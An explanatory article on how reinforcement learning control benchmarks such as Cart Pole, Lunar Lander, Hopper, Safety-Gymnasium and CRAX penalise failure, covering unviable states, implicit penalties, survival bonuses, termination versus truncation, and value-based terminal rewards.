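# Penalising failure in reinforcement learning control benchmarks: reward design, unsafe states and real-world risk

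## How control benchmarks score an agent, and what they call failure

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and gradually shifts towards behaviour that earns higher scores. Researchers develop and compare agents on control benchmarks, which are simulated machines with fixed rules that any laboratory can run. An agent may have to balance a pole, land a spacecraft, walk on two legs or steer past obstacles. In each task it can fail in a way that would matter on real hardware, for example by dropping the pole, crashing the spacecraft or falling over. The benchmark's designer decides how such a failure affects the score, which is the agent's only way of learning that the failure was bad.

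### A pole on a cart

In one of the oldest of these tasks, an agent pushes a cart along a short track to keep a pole upright on it. The pole is hinged so that it can tip left or right. Anderson (1987), in *Strategy Learning with Multilayer Connectionist Representations*, used a simulation in which the agent pushes left or right fifty times a second, always with a force of 10 newtons. The agent cannot choose to do nothing, so the pole never stands still for long.

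The *state* is the condition of the machine at one moment. Here four numbers describe it: the cart's position and velocity, the pole's angle, and the speed at which that angle is changing. An *action* is what the agent does in that state, in this case a push to one side. The simulation then works out the next state and returns a *reward*, which is a single number. *Basic Usage*, the introduction to a widely used library of such tasks called Gymnasium, presents this exchange as a loop that repeats until the attempt, or *episode*, is over. Training changes the agent's *policy*, the rule that gives for every state the action to take, or the probability of taking each one.

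A single reward is a poor guide, because a push that looks harmless now may drop the pole half a second later. The agent therefore tries to maximise the *return*, the sum of an episode's rewards. Many designs make later rewards count for less by means of a *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 written γ. The return from the present step onward is then

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on. Anderson set γ to 0.9 and gave a reward of −1 when the pole fell and 0 on every other step. A fall on the very next step therefore counts as −1. A fall on the tenth step counts as about −0.39, and a fall on the fiftieth, one second of simulated time away, as about −0.006. Seen from the start of an episode, a policy that drops the pole after a second scores almost the same as one that keeps it up all day.

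The *value function* gives the return an agent can expect from each state if it keeps following a given policy. Barto, Sutton and Watkins explain in *Sequential Decision Problems and Neural Networks* that it turns future consequences into a number available when the agent has to choose.

### What counts as failure

A *failure state* is a state that the designer has labelled as one the system should never enter. In Anderson's task, the system fails when the pole leans more than 12° from vertical or the cart is more than 2.4 metres from the middle of the track. Such limits need not mark the point where recovery becomes physically impossible. Under Anderson's equations of motion, pushing the cart in under a motionless pole leaning at 12° still swings the pole back up, and gravity overcomes the push only past roughly 43°. Other designers do set the limit at that point. In the inverted pendulum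 of *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023), failure begins at about 0.5 radians, or 29°, because beyond that angle the motor's maximum torque cannot overcome gravity.

Benchmarks attach different consequences to these states. A *failure penalty* is a negative reward for entering a failure state. A *survival bonus* is a positive reward for every step on which the agent has not failed, so an agent that falls can lose the rewards it would have received by staying upright.

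Failure often ends the episode as well. *Termination* occurs when an event in the task, such as dropping the pole, ends the episode and the agent can earn no more reward. *Truncation* occurs when a time limit ends the episode although the task could have continued, as when the pole is still upright.

Some benchmarks also record a *cost*, a signal separate from the reward that marks unsafe steps or events. A robot that reaches its goal but hits things on the way can then get a high reward and a high cost, rather than a single score that combines the two.

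### States that are lost before they fail

A pole can be past saving while it is still inside the limit. Suppose it leans 10° and is tipping further at 1 radian per second, about 57° per second. It has 2° left. The agent's best move is to push the cart in the direction of the lean, which brings the hinge back under the pole. Anderson's simulation has a 1-kilogram cart and a 0.1-kilogram pole whose centre of mass lies half a metre from the hinge, and with those figures the push slows the tipping at about 11.7 radians per second squared. The angle that the pole needs in order to stop is its speed squared divided by twice that deceleration:

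1² ÷ (2 × 11.7) ≈ 0.043 radians ≈ 2.5°

The pole needs 2.5° of room but has only 2°. In the simulation, it crosses the limit two time steps (0.04 seconds) later, whichever way the agent pushes.

Speed alone can also make a pole impossible to save. A pole that is exactly vertical but swinging at 2.5 radians per second passes 12° on the sixth step, even if every push goes the right way.

Such a state is *unviable*, meaning it has not failed yet but no action from it can prevent failure. The *time to failure* is the number of steps between entering an unviable state and failing. The *viability kernel*, a term from viability theory, is the set of all states from which some policy can avoid failure for ever. Moving the failure line does not get rid of unviable states. The pendulum with its line at 29° still has them, because when it is just inside the line and moving outward fast, there is almost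 no spare torque to stop it.

The time to failure can be much longer than a few hundredths of a second. In *Learning from Outside the Viability Kernel*, Heim and Spröwitz (2018) studied a simulated hopping leg, modelled as a point mass on a spring. They described each hop by the share of the body's energy at the top of the hop that is in its height rather than its forward speed. When that share is 0.675 or more, the leg can always keep hopping if it lands at a suitable angle. Below 0.675, every landing angle leads either to an immediate fall or to a series of lower and lower hops that ends with the body hitting the ground. Heim and Spröwitz call these states "doomed to fail", although an observer who watched only for falls would not see a failure while the leg was still hopping.

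In a doomed state, the agent will fall whatever it does, but its choice of action can still determine whether it falls now or three hops later. Heim and Spröwitz gave their agent a fixed reward per hop. If it fell immediately from every starting state early in training, it always scored zero and had nothing to learn from. When they also let early training start in doomed states, where a badly tuned agent could often manage one more hop, 60% more of their learning trials succeeded.

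Papers differ on which states they call safe. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls every state outside the failure set safe, including some that inevitably lead to failure. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) calls those states unsafe. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) distinguishes the safe set from the largest feasible set within it. A claim that an agent "stayed in safe states" may therefore mean only that it had not yet failed, or that it could still avoid failure. In the example above, the pole at 10° counts as safe under the first definition, although it will fail a twenty-fifth of a second later.

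Massiani, Heim and colleagues point out that requiring a controller to stay out of the failure set at each step is not enough, because it may reach a state where it can no longer comply. By then the mistake has already been made. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) calls the state-action pair where this mistake occurs *critical*, meaning that the state is viable but the action leads out of the viability kernel. A rule that penalises only the failure state puts no penalty directly on that pair. The penalty comes after a run of steps in which no action could have prevented failure, and the learning method has to carry it back, step by step, to the last choice that could have made a difference.

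### From a failure signal to a separate cost

The pole-balancing task that later researchers copied has a forerunner in BOXES, a 1968 program by Donald Michie and R. A. Chambers that UNSW's *BOXES* describes as one of the first examples of reinforcement learning. The standard version comes from Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983), in *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems*. Their agent received no instructions and no running score. Its only training information was a "failure signal", which came when the pole passed a critical angle or the cart hit an end of the track. Selfridge, Sutton and Barto explain in *Training and Tracking in Robotics* that this is difficult because a failure usually follows a long series of decisions, and it is hard to tell which of them were responsible.

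The 1983 system dealt with this by learning two things at once. One component chose the pushes. The other, called the critic, learned to predict failure. Anderson's 1987 version shows how the two fitted together. The critic assigns each state a value v, its forecast of the discounted failure signals to come. After each step the system computes

r + γ · v(new state) − v(old state)

where r is the reward just received. Until the pole falls r is zero, so the whole of the feedback is the change in the forecast. If the outlook improved, the system makes the push it has just tried more likely in similar states, and if the outlook worsened, less likely. After the first few falls, only the states immediately before a fall have low values. A push that leads into one of those states then lowers the forecast, so the states one step earlier acquire low values in their turn, and the warning spreads backwards.

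After training, Anderson's critic gave its lowest values to states in which the pole was leaning and moving in the same direction. Unviable states lie in these regions, but the match is only approximate because such a critic predicts failure under the agent's current policy. Early in training that policy is poor, so the critic gives low values to many states from which a better controller could recover.

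Learning to balance the pole took many falls. Selfridge and colleagues report that, with the state space divided by hand into 162 regions, the pole typically fell about 70 times before the 1983 method balanced it for 10,000 steps. Anderson's system had to find useful features in raw measurements by itself. His two-layer network learned the task but failed about 8,000 times in runs of 500,000 steps, while a one-layer network failed about 27,000 times and ended up hardly better than random pushing. A fall in simulation uses only computing time, but falls are a bigger problem on hardware. Jervis and Fallside (1992), in *Pole Balancing on a Real Rig Using a Reinforcement Learning Controller*, reported that the 1983 controller had learned on a real pendulum, which they believed was the first such case.

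Selfridge and colleagues also found that the effect of each penalty depended on its size relative to the other, since both were added into the same total, a problem that persists in the field. To keep the pole out of a band within 1° of vertical, they penalised the agent whenever the pole was there, by one tenth of the penalty for failure. The share of time that the pole spent in the band fell from 22% to 8%. A larger penalty reduced it further, but the agent then began to fail more often, because the penalty for failure was now smaller by comparison.

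For years, laboratories tended to write their own versions of such tasks. OpenAI Gym, a shared collection released in 2016 and now continued as Gymnasium, gave researchers common code and rules. Gymnasium's *Cart Pole* traces the collection's pole task to the 1983 paper, but the task gives a survival bonus by default, whereas the original had only a failure signal. Researchers who report results on "the pole task" may therefore have trained their agents on different rewards.

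OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) records unsafe events separately from the reward. A simulated robot crosses a cluttered space to reach a goal or push an object, and each collision with the clutter adds to a separate measure, called cost, without changing the task reward. The designer can then set a limit on cost instead of guessing how much reward to deduct for each collision. OpenAI also trained ordinary agents in these environments without a cost limit, and they often behaved unsafely in pursuit of reward.

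Designers today can choose among all of these arrangements, and readers of published results will encounter every one of them. Both need to know what a given benchmark does when the agent fails, which is often determined by a few lines of code. They also need to know whether a large enough penalty will keep an agent out of unsafe states, including those where failure is certain but has not yet happened. When one agent fails less often than another on a benchmark, they have to judge how much they can infer from that about real-world danger.

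## Reading what a benchmark does when the agent fails

A failure rule has a condition, which picks out the failure states, and a consequence, which can be the end of the episode, a negative reward, a recorded cost or nothing. Most benchmarks implement both in a few lines of the `step` function, which moves the simulation forward by one time step and returns the results. The documentation's summary of those lines does not always match the code.

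The quickest way to find the rule is usually to search the source for `terminated`. According to *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, a post by the Farama Foundation, which maintains Gymnasium, `step` has returned separate values for termination and truncation since version 0.26 of OpenAI Gym. Older code returns a single value, `done`, for both, so a script that counts every `done` as a failure also counts episodes in which the agent lasted until the time limit.

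Even a termination is not always a failure, because some tasks also terminate when the agent succeeds. In the Farama Foundation's *Car Racing*, an episode terminates when the car completes its lap or drives off the map, and a separate value, `lap_finished`, shows which happened.

### The lunar lander's rule in prose and in code

In Lunar Lander, the agent fires a main engine and two side engines to land a spacecraft on a pad. It fails if the craft's body touches the ground or the craft leaves the screen. Either event ends the episode with a reward of −100.

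Descriptions of the task have differed on how that −100 enters the score. The release version of the Farama Foundation's *Lunar Lander*, as of June 2026, called it an "additional reward", which suggests that it is added to the step's ordinary reward. In the current version, the −100 replaces the ordinary reward and applies to leaving the screen as well as to crashing.

The code supports the current wording. In Klimov's *lunar_lander.py*, from OpenAI Gym, `step` first calculates the ordinary reward. If the lander has crashed or left the screen, `step` then runs `reward = -100`, which overwrites that reward. Adding the penalty to the ordinary reward would instead require `reward -= 100`.

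The difference can be large. The ordinary reward compares the craft before and after the step, and slowing down earns points. With the scaling in the code, a craft falling at 5 metres per second is about 67 points worse off than one at rest. If it hits the ground at that speed and stops immediately, the ordinary reward for the crashing step is about +67. Adding a penalty of 100 would bring that to about −33, so the reward for stopping would offset two thirds of the penalty.

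The code also defines failure narrowly. It checks only the horizontal coordinate to decide whether the craft has left the screen, so a craft that climbs out of the top has not failed. It counts any contact between the body and the ground as a crash but does not measure the speed of impact, so a very hard landing on the legs is not a crash if the body stays clear of the ground.

For several tasks, the documentation lists a range of observable values that is wider than the limits at which the episode ends, so readers can mistake one for the other. The lander's horizontal coordinate has a listed range of −2.5 to 2.5, but the episode ends at −1 or 1. For the pole on the cart, Gymnasium lists angles up to 24° and positions up to 4.8 metres, twice the failure limits.

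### Tasks in which failure only stops the rewards

Gymnasium's Cart Pole has the same failure limits as Anderson's task but no failure penalty. The agent receives its survival bonus of +1 even for the step on which the pole falls, and the only consequence is that no more rewards follow.

Losing those rewards works as an *implicit penalty*, and the discount factor determines its size. Suppose that γ is 0.99, a common choice, and that an agent drops a pole it could have balanced for ever. Counted from the step of the fall, it forfeits

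0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + … = 0.99 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 99

units of return. This is an upper limit. An agent that would have dropped the pole 50 steps later anyway loses only about 39 units, and one that would have dropped it 20 steps later loses 18. The implicit penalty is therefore small early in training, when every attempt is short, and grows as the agent improves.

The implicit penalty also depends on the discount factor γ, which researchers choose when they set up the training method and which is not part of the benchmark. The penalty's upper limit is 9 units when γ is 0.9 and 999 when γ is 0.999. Two laboratories running identical Cart Pole code can therefore train their agents against implicit penalties that differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

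Published scores are normally undiscounted, so an episode's score in Cart Pole is the number of steps it lasted, up to the limit of 500. An agent that drops the pole on step 500 gets the same perfect score as one that never drops it. Gymnasium also lists a "reward threshold" of 475, and researchers often consider the task solved at that score. An agent can average 475 by balancing the pole for all 500 steps in nine episodes out of ten and dropping it on step 250 in the tenth.

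Cart Pole has an option, `sutton_barto_reward`, that restores a pure failure signal like that of the 1983 task. The agent then receives 0 on every step and −1 when it fails. This looks like a very different reward, but for an agent that discounts, the two are almost equivalent. If the pole falls on step T, the returns from the start of the episode are

default: 1 + γ + γ² + … + γᵀ⁻¹ = (1 − γᵀ) ÷ (1 − γ)

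with the option: −γᵀ⁻¹

With γ at 0.99, a little algebra gives

default return = 100 + 99 × (return with the option)

A policy that does better under one reward therefore does better under the other. A bonus of +1 per step amounts to a penalty of 99 for failing, plus a constant that no policy can change. The equation assumes that the training method does not treat the time limit as a real end to the task.

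Like Anderson's reward, both versions also have the weakness that a late fall hardly counts. With the option on, a fall on step 500 counts as only about −0.007. Under the default reward, an agent that falls on step 500 has a return of 99.3, against 100 for one that never falls. Either way, an agent that can already balance the pole for ten simulated seconds gains less than 1% by learning to balance it indefinitely.

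Without discounting, the two rewards are no longer equivalent. The default still rewards each step, so a later fall scores higher than an earlier one. With the option, a fall lowers the return by 1 whenever it happens, so delaying it gains the agent nothing unless the agent can last until the time limit. The listed reward threshold accordingly changes from 475 to 0, which an agent can reach only by never failing.

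### Legged robots and the survival bonus

Gymnasium's one-legged Hopper, two-legged Walker2D and four-legged Ant are simulated walking robots that follow much the same pattern as Cart Pole. Each receives a reward for moving forward, a small deduction for large motor commands, and a survival bonus of +1 for every step on which it is "healthy". By default, the episode ends as soon as the robot becomes unhealthy.

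The definition of "healthy" varies among the Farama Foundation's robots. In *Hopper*, the torso must stay above 0.7 metres and within 0.2 radians, or about 11°, of upright. In *Walker2D*, it must stay between 0.8 and 2 metres and can lean up to 1 radian, or about 57°. *Ant* sets a height range of 0.2 to 1 metre but no limit on tilt, so an Ant lying on its back is healthy if the centre of its torso is at least 0.2 metres off the ground, while one that jumps too high has failed. Hopper also becomes unhealthy if almost any of its measurements goes above 100 or below −100, which is more likely to mean that the simulation has broken down than that the robot has fallen.

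The implicit penalty can be larger here than in Cart Pole because the robot also loses the reward for forward movement. Hopper's reward threshold of 3,800 points over 1,000 steps is 3.8 points per step. With γ at 0.99, a Hopper at this level loses up to 3.8 × 99, or about 376 points, when it falls. At Ant's threshold of 6,000 points, the loss is up to about 594. A faster robot therefore loses more by falling, although nobody has set a higher penalty for it.

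In these sums, about 63% of the implicit penalty comes from the first 100 steps after the fall. That is 0.8 seconds of movement for Hopper, whose steps last 0.008 seconds, and five seconds for Ant, whose steps last 0.05 seconds. The same discount factor therefore gives the two robots very different time horizons in training.

The penalty for falling also depends on the version of the task. Before version 5, these tasks gave robots the survival bonus even on unhealthy steps. When a fall ends the episode, this error adds only one point, on the step where the robot falls. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* nevertheless reports that correcting it led to faster learning. In version 5, the robot also loses the bonus for the step on which it falls, so the most survival bonus it can lose rises from 99 to 100 points.

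The same post suggests settings for models of three commercial robots. The four-legged ANYmal B counts as healthy when its torso is between 0.48 and 0.68 metres high, the smaller Unitree Go1 between 0.195 and 0.75 metres, and the humanoid OP3 between 0.275 and 0.5 metres. None of the three examples adds a penalty for falling or changes the survival bonus. The main safety decision left to the user is which states to count as healthy.

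Recent benchmarks still use this arrangement. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) presents a suite of robot tasks for testing safe reinforcement learning. In two of its walking tasks, Pathway and Lift, the reward includes a survival bonus but no negative term for a fall.

### Tasks with a penalty of 100 points

Lunar Lander, Bipedal Walker and Car Racing all deduct 100 points for failure. The relative weight of this penalty varies because the other rewards differ.

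The lander starts about 1.4 units above the pad in the code's coordinates and earns 100 points for each unit of distance it closes, so reaching the pad is worth about 140 points. A craft that descends slowly and then tips over so that its body touches the ground keeps nearly all of these points. After the 100-point penalty, it finishes with up to about 40, before deductions for fuel. A craft that lands properly gets the same 140 points for its approach, plus 10 for each leg on the ground and 100 for coming to rest, or about 260 in all. Landing on the pad therefore scores about 220 points more than crashing on it, and the explicit penalty accounts for less than half of that difference.

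The lander receives 100 points for coming to rest, whether on or off the pad. It loses points for distance if it lands off the pad, but this does not count as failure.

Bipedal Walker is a separate task from Walker2D. According to the Farama Foundation's *Bipedal Walker*, the robot can earn a little over 300 points by walking to the far end of the terrain. If its hull touches the ground, it gets −100 and the episode ends. The documentation doesn't specify whether the −100 replaces the step's reward or adds to it, so a reader has to check the code. A robot that falls halfway has earned about 150 points and finishes with about 50, while one that stands still for the whole episode finishes with about 0. Any fall after roughly the first third of the course therefore scores better than standing still.

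In Car Racing, the agent drives a car round a track made of tiles. It receives 1,000/N points the first time it reaches each of the track's N tiles, and loses 0.1 points per frame. A car that spins onto the grass and returns to the track loses only the usual 0.1 points for each frame it spends there. The −100 penalty applies only when the car leaves the playfield, which the Farama Foundation describes as "far off the track", and it replaces that step's ordinary reward.

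A car that leaves the playfield on frame 400 after covering half the tiles finishes with about 360 points. A car that never moves loses 0.1 points on each of 1,000 frames, or about 100 points in total, as much as the penalty for leaving the playfield. A good driver that leaves the playfield loses more from the tiles it can no longer reach, worth up to 1,000 points, than from the penalty.

### Tasks that record a separate cost

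Like OpenAI's Safety Gym, later suites keep cost separate from reward. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extends that collection with more robots and tasks. A robot in this suite can incur a cost by entering an area marked as a hazard, touching a pillar, touching or moving a fragile vase, or crossing a boundary wall. Walking robots can also incur a cost for moving too fast.

Such descriptions need careful reading, because a cost can apply to an event or to a state. Ji and colleagues write that the robot incurs a cost for crossing the boundary wall from the inside to the outside. A robot that crosses and stays outside for 300 steps would have a total cost of 1 if only the moment of crossing counts, or 300 if every step outside counts. The speed rule is also ambiguous. Ji and colleagues describe the cost as the magnitude of the robot's velocity, which read literally would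 penalise all movement. Tomilin and colleagues, who reproduced the Ant version of the task, add a fixed cost for each step on which the speed exceeds 2.62 metres per second.

CRAX, the suite by Tomilin and colleagues, gives a formula for every cost. In its Goal task, a robot crosses an arena to reach a series of targets. If it enters a round hazard zone, the cost of that step is

c × max(0, 1 − d/r)

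where d is the robot's distance from the centre of the zone, r is the zone's radius and c is a weight. The cost is zero at the edge and rises steadily to c at the centre. Solid obstacles, by contrast, carry a fixed cost for each step of contact.

In Pathway, a two-legged robot walks along a path with hazard zones, and the cost depends on where it puts its feet. The formula is similar to the Goal task's but squares the depth term. A foot one tenth of the way from a zone's edge to its centre costs 0.01 of the maximum, compared with 0.1 in the Goal task. A robot can therefore step that far into a zone a hundred times for the same total cost as one step on its centre.

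Other CRAX tasks use costs to enforce movement rules. In Height, the cost rises as a humanoid's body goes above a limit representing a low ceiling. In Lift, a six-legged robot incurs a cost whenever one of its restricted feet touches the floor. Putting a foot down is not dangerous in itself, so a high cost in Lift measures rule-breaking rather than damage.

Tomilin and colleagues call a policy safe when its average cost per episode is below 25. This limit is the same for every task, although episode lengths differ. If each unsafe step costs 1, a robot arm in the 200-step Reach task can touch hazards on almost one step in eight and still count as safe. In the 2,000-step Velocity task, a robot can break the speed limit on only about one step in eighty. At the easiest level of Pathway and Height, even an agent trained to ignore cost stays under 25, so passing there is weak evidence that a safety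 method works.

A robot can usually carry on after hitting an obstacle, but a fall can end the episode. In CRAX, the episode ends when Ant, Humanoid, Spider, Walker2d or Hopper leaves its healthy range. Safety-Gymnasium's documentation describes a similar rule for its Ant, whose episode ends when it falls headfirst. Pathway is the only CRAX task whose cost formula includes a penalty for falling. In the others, a fall stops the cost from rising further. A humanoid that falls after 20 steps of the Velocity task cannot have spent more than 20 steps above the speed limit. If each of those steps costs 1, its total cost stays below the limit of 25 and it counts as safe, although its reward will be poor.

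### Boundaries and falls that cost nothing

Some tasks have no failure rule. In the Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah*, a two-legged runner receives a reward for forward speed, with a deduction for large motor commands. The episode never terminates, and the reward does not depend on the runner's posture. If the runner tips over and slides forward on its back, it receives the same reward for speed as it would moving equally fast on its feet.

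In Mountain Car, the agent drives an underpowered car out of a valley and has to rock back and forth to build up speed. In the Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car*, hitting the wall at either end of the track only sets the car's velocity to zero, so the boundary is harmless even though it looks dangerous.

Under the equations given there, hitting the left-hand wall can even be useful. The wall stands partway up the opposite slope, and a car at rest against it can reach the right-hand end of the track just by accelerating to the right, which it can't do from a standstill at the bottom of the valley. Repeated collisions with the wall can therefore be part of a good solution to this task, even though a person watching might count each one as a failure.

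### The tasks side by side

In the table, the implicit losses for Cart Pole and the three legged robots below it assume a γ of 0.99. Those for the tasks with a 100-point penalty are undiscounted.

| Task | What counts as failure | Does the episode end? | Explicit penalty | Largest implicit loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole, default | Pole beyond 12° or cart beyond 2.4 m | Yes | None | 99 |
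| Cart Pole with `sutton_barto_reward` | Same | Yes | −1 | None |
| Hopper | Torso too low or tilted beyond 0.2 radians | Yes, by default | None | 100 from the bonus; about 377 in all at the reward threshold |
| Walker2D | Torso outside 0.8–2 m or tilted beyond 1 radian | Yes, by default | None | 100 from the bonus, plus 99 for each metre per second of speed |
| Ant | Torso outside 0.2–1 m | Yes, by default | None | 100 from the bonus; about 595 in all at the reward threshold |
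| Lunar Lander | Body touches the ground, or craft leaves the screen sideways | Yes | −100, replacing the step's reward | 100 for coming to rest, plus points for the rest of the approach |
| Bipedal Walker | Hull touches the ground | Yes | −100 | About 300 |
| Car Racing | Car leaves the playfield | Yes | −100, replacing the step's reward | Up to 1,000 |
| CRAX, hazards in Goal | Contact with an obstacle or entry into a hazard zone | No | None in the reward; recorded as cost | None |
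| CRAX, falls in Pathway | Torso outside its healthy range | Yes | None in the reward; recorded as cost | Survival bonus and forward reward |
| Half Cheetah | Nothing | No | None | None |
| Mountain Car | Nothing; the wall stops the car | No | None | None |

Most of these entries describe default settings, which a user can change with a single argument. For example, setting `terminate_when_unhealthy` to false lets Hopper's episode continue after a fall, so the robot can collect more rewards if it gets up or slides forward. A published result is therefore hard to interpret without the task's version number, any non-default arguments, and the discount factor used in training.

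## Deciding whether failure ends the episode

When a failure ends the episode, the agent's return from that point on is zero. Ending the episode can therefore discourage failure in tasks where the agent would otherwise keep earning positive rewards, but encourage it in tasks where the agent would keep receiving negative ones.

### When falling is the best move

Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal, a common way to make an agent hurry. The goal is 50 steps away, and a fall ends the episode. Without discounting, walking to the goal gives a return of −50, while falling on the first step gives −1. A failure penalty of P points lowers the return for falling on the first step to −1 − P, which is still better than walking to the goal if P is below 49.

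The threshold depends on the distance to the goal and the agent's skill. It is 199 points if the goal is 200 steps away and only 9 if it is 10 steps away. An untrained robot that wanders until a 1,000-step time limit has a return of −1,000, so falling immediately is better for it unless the penalty exceeds 999. A penalty of 100 would be enough for a robot that knows the way to a nearby goal, but an untrained one may learn to fall before it has found the goal.

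Zhao, Cathomen and colleagues (2026), in *AGILE*, a workflow for training humanoid robots, state that the reward for failing must be lower than the value of continuing in every state where the episode can end. Otherwise the agent "prefers dying over continuing". To detect this, they tell users to look for an average episode length that collapses to nearly zero. Increasing the penalty is the immediate fix, but the right size differs between tasks and can change during training as the agent's expected return changes.

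Many designers still set the penalty by hand. *Bridging the Gap* (Sabatini, Li and Hutter, 2026) lists a termination penalty of 200 for two humanoids and none for its four-legged robots. One of the humanoids, the Unitree H1, can earn at most 2 points per step for following speed and turning commands. With the γ of 0.97 that the paper uses for one of its training methods, the robot loses at most about 65 points of that reward by falling. The explicit penalty is therefore about three times as large as this implicit one.

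A designer can also let the episode continue after a fall. In the example above, the fallen robot would keep losing a point per step until it got up and reached the goal, so it would gain nothing by falling, even without a separate penalty for falls. The drawback is wasted training time. If the robot falls on step 20 of a 1,000-step episode and cannot get up, 98% of the data from that episode shows it lying on the ground.

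### Survival bonuses and the robot that stands still

A survival bonus can make the rewards positive, so that ending the episode becomes a loss again. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *HuMBLE*, do this when they train humanoids, including Boston Dynamics' Atlas, to walk like people. Part of their reward measures how closely the robot follows recorded human motion. For each quantity it tracks, such as the speed of the torso, the robot receives a multiple of

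5 × exp(−e/10) − e²

where e is the size of the error, scaled by how much that quantity normally varies. This is positive for small errors, but it turns negative when e passes about 2 and then drops quickly. A robot that tracks badly would therefore gain by ending the episode. Zhang and colleagues add a constant reward on every step to discourage this and to keep the total positive.

Adding a constant to the reward at every step is harmless in a task that never ends, because it raises the return of every policy by the same amount. When some policies produce longer episodes than others, the constant favours the longer episodes. In the earlier example, adding 2 points per step changes the step reward from −1 to +1. The robot no longer gains by falling, but walking straight to the goal now earns 50 points, while circling the goal until the time limit earns 1,000.

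If moving carries a risk of falling, a large bonus can also teach the agent to stand still. Take a robot that receives 1 point per step for staying up and another point per step for walking. Early in training it falls, on average, once in every 50 steps of walking. With γ at 0.99, the two options are worth

standing still: 1 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 100

walking: 2 ÷ (1 − 0.99 × 0.98) ≈ 67

Standing still is worth more than walking until the robot can walk about 100 steps between falls, and the robot gets no practice at walking while it stands. With a bonus of 0.2 instead of 1, standing is worth 20 and walking about 40, so the reward encourages walking.

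Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Light-Loco-Parkour*, ran into this fault while training a 90-centimetre humanoid to cross obstacles. On the hardest terrain, such as stepping stones and balance beams, the robot tended to stop in front of the obstacle to avoid falling. Their reward includes terms that act as a survival bonus, though none is labelled as one. When commanded to walk straight ahead, a robot that stands upright and motionless still collects 3.1 of the 5.1 points per step available for following the command and staying upright.

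Their solution was a bonus of 1.5 points whenever the robot's forward speed is between 0.3 and 1.5 times the commanded speed. Standing still then earns 47% of the available points instead of 61%. The wide range also lets the robot slow down on climbs without losing the bonus.

### Why a time limit must not count as a failure

An episode can also stop because its time is up, and the learning method has to treat that differently from a fall. Most methods, like Anderson's critic, adjust the value function V after every step. If the agent moves from state s to state s′ and receives reward r, the method moves V(s) towards a target:

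- after an ordinary step, r + γV(s′)
- at termination, r
- at truncation, r + γV(s′)

Using the current estimate V(s′) in the target is called *bootstrapping*. The V(s′) term drops out only at termination, when no future reward remains.

Suppose a program treats truncation as termination in Cart Pole, with γ at 0.99 and a limit of 500 steps. A pole that the agent can balance for ever should have a value of 100. On the last step of each episode, however, the target is 1 instead of 100. If the agent cannot see the clock and the balanced pole looks the same on every step, one target in 500 is wrong, and the learned value settles at

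1 ÷ (1 − 0.99 × 499/500) ≈ 83

With a limit of 100 steps, it settles at about 50. The agent also receives misleading feedback about its last push, because the value drops as sharply as if the pole had fallen, even though the push was sound.

The opposite mistake is to bootstrap after a fall, which removes the failure signal because the target in Cart Pole is then 1 + γV(s′) whether or not the pole has fallen. Simulators often reset immediately, so the s′ they return may already be the start of the next episode. A fall then appears to lead straight to an upright pole, with no penalty.

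*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated the first error in a small grid with two goals, one more rewarding than the other. The agent that bootstrapped at the time limit learned to always head for the more rewarding goal, which is the best policy when the task has no limit. The agent that treated the time limit as the end of the task did not learn this policy.

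The Farama Foundation found that many programs written for OpenAI Gym treated every `done` as a termination, even though the library recorded separately whether time had run out. The foundation's *Handling Time Limits* now recommends multiplying the bootstrapped term by `(1 - terminated)` instead of `(1 - done)`. In Gymnasium, a separate piece of code called a wrapper normally applies the time limit and reports it as `truncated`. A designer who writes a time limit into the task itself and reports it as `terminated` repeats the old error.

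Methods that reuse old experience need more care. Sabatini and colleagues worked on Soft Actor-Critic, which stores past steps and learns from them many times. A value calculated when the step was recorded would be out of date by the time the method used it. They therefore store the last state before the reset, together with two markers, d for any ending and b for a time limit. The bootstrapped term is multiplied by

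m = b + 1 − d

which is 0 after a failure and 1 in every other case. With this change and several others, including better initial exploration, Soft Actor-Critic matched the standard method for training legged robots on all the robots they tested. Because they made the changes together, that result does not show how much the treatment of time limits contributed.

The designer has to make this choice for every event that can stop an episode. Chen and colleagues use six:

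| Event | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Time limit | Truncation |
| Robot comes within 2 m of the edge of its terrain | Truncation |
| A joint turns faster than 50 radians per second | Truncation |
| Torso touches something with more than 1 newton of force | Failure |
| Body accelerates at more than 40 m/s² | Failure |
| Body tilts more than 63° from upright | Failure, with a 1% chance of ending the episode on each step |

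They treat the limit on joint speed as a numerical safeguard, so exceeding it does not count against the policy. In Gymnasium's Hopper, by contrast, a probable simulation fault counts as a failure.

### Setting the terminal reward from the value function

A hand-set penalty works only while it is worse than continuing, and the value of continuing changes throughout training. Zhao and colleagues therefore calculate the terminal reward from the learned value function. When an episode ends in state x, they replace the final reward r with

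r + γV(x) − σ after a failure

r + γV(x) + σ after a success

r + γV(x) after a time limit

The term γV(x) makes ending the episode worth about as much as continuing it, and the fixed amount σ then makes failure worse than continuing, or success better. In the example with a goal 50 steps away, the value of continuing after the first step is −49. With σ at 5 and no discounting, an immediate fall is worth −1 − 49 − 5 = −55, compared with −50 for walking to the goal. For an agent early in training, with an expected return of −1,000, a fall is worth −1,005. Falling is 5 points worse in both cases, without any adjustment to the penalty.

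Zhao and colleagues also rescale rewards during training to keep their typical size constant, which lets them use a σ of 5 for every task. The offset can have a larger effect than its size suggests because V(x) appears in the target for state x itself, so each reduction feeds into the next. With γ at 0.99, Zhao and colleagues put the total effect at 5 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 500 points.

They compared this method with a manually tuned termination penalty on a task in which the Booster T1 humanoid has to stand up. They trained five times with each method, using a different random seed each time. With the calculated terminal reward, more episodes lasted until the time limit, so fewer ended in failure, and the results varied much less between seeds. The comparison covers only one task and one tuned penalty, so it is limited evidence for a method meant to make tuning unnecessary on all tasks.

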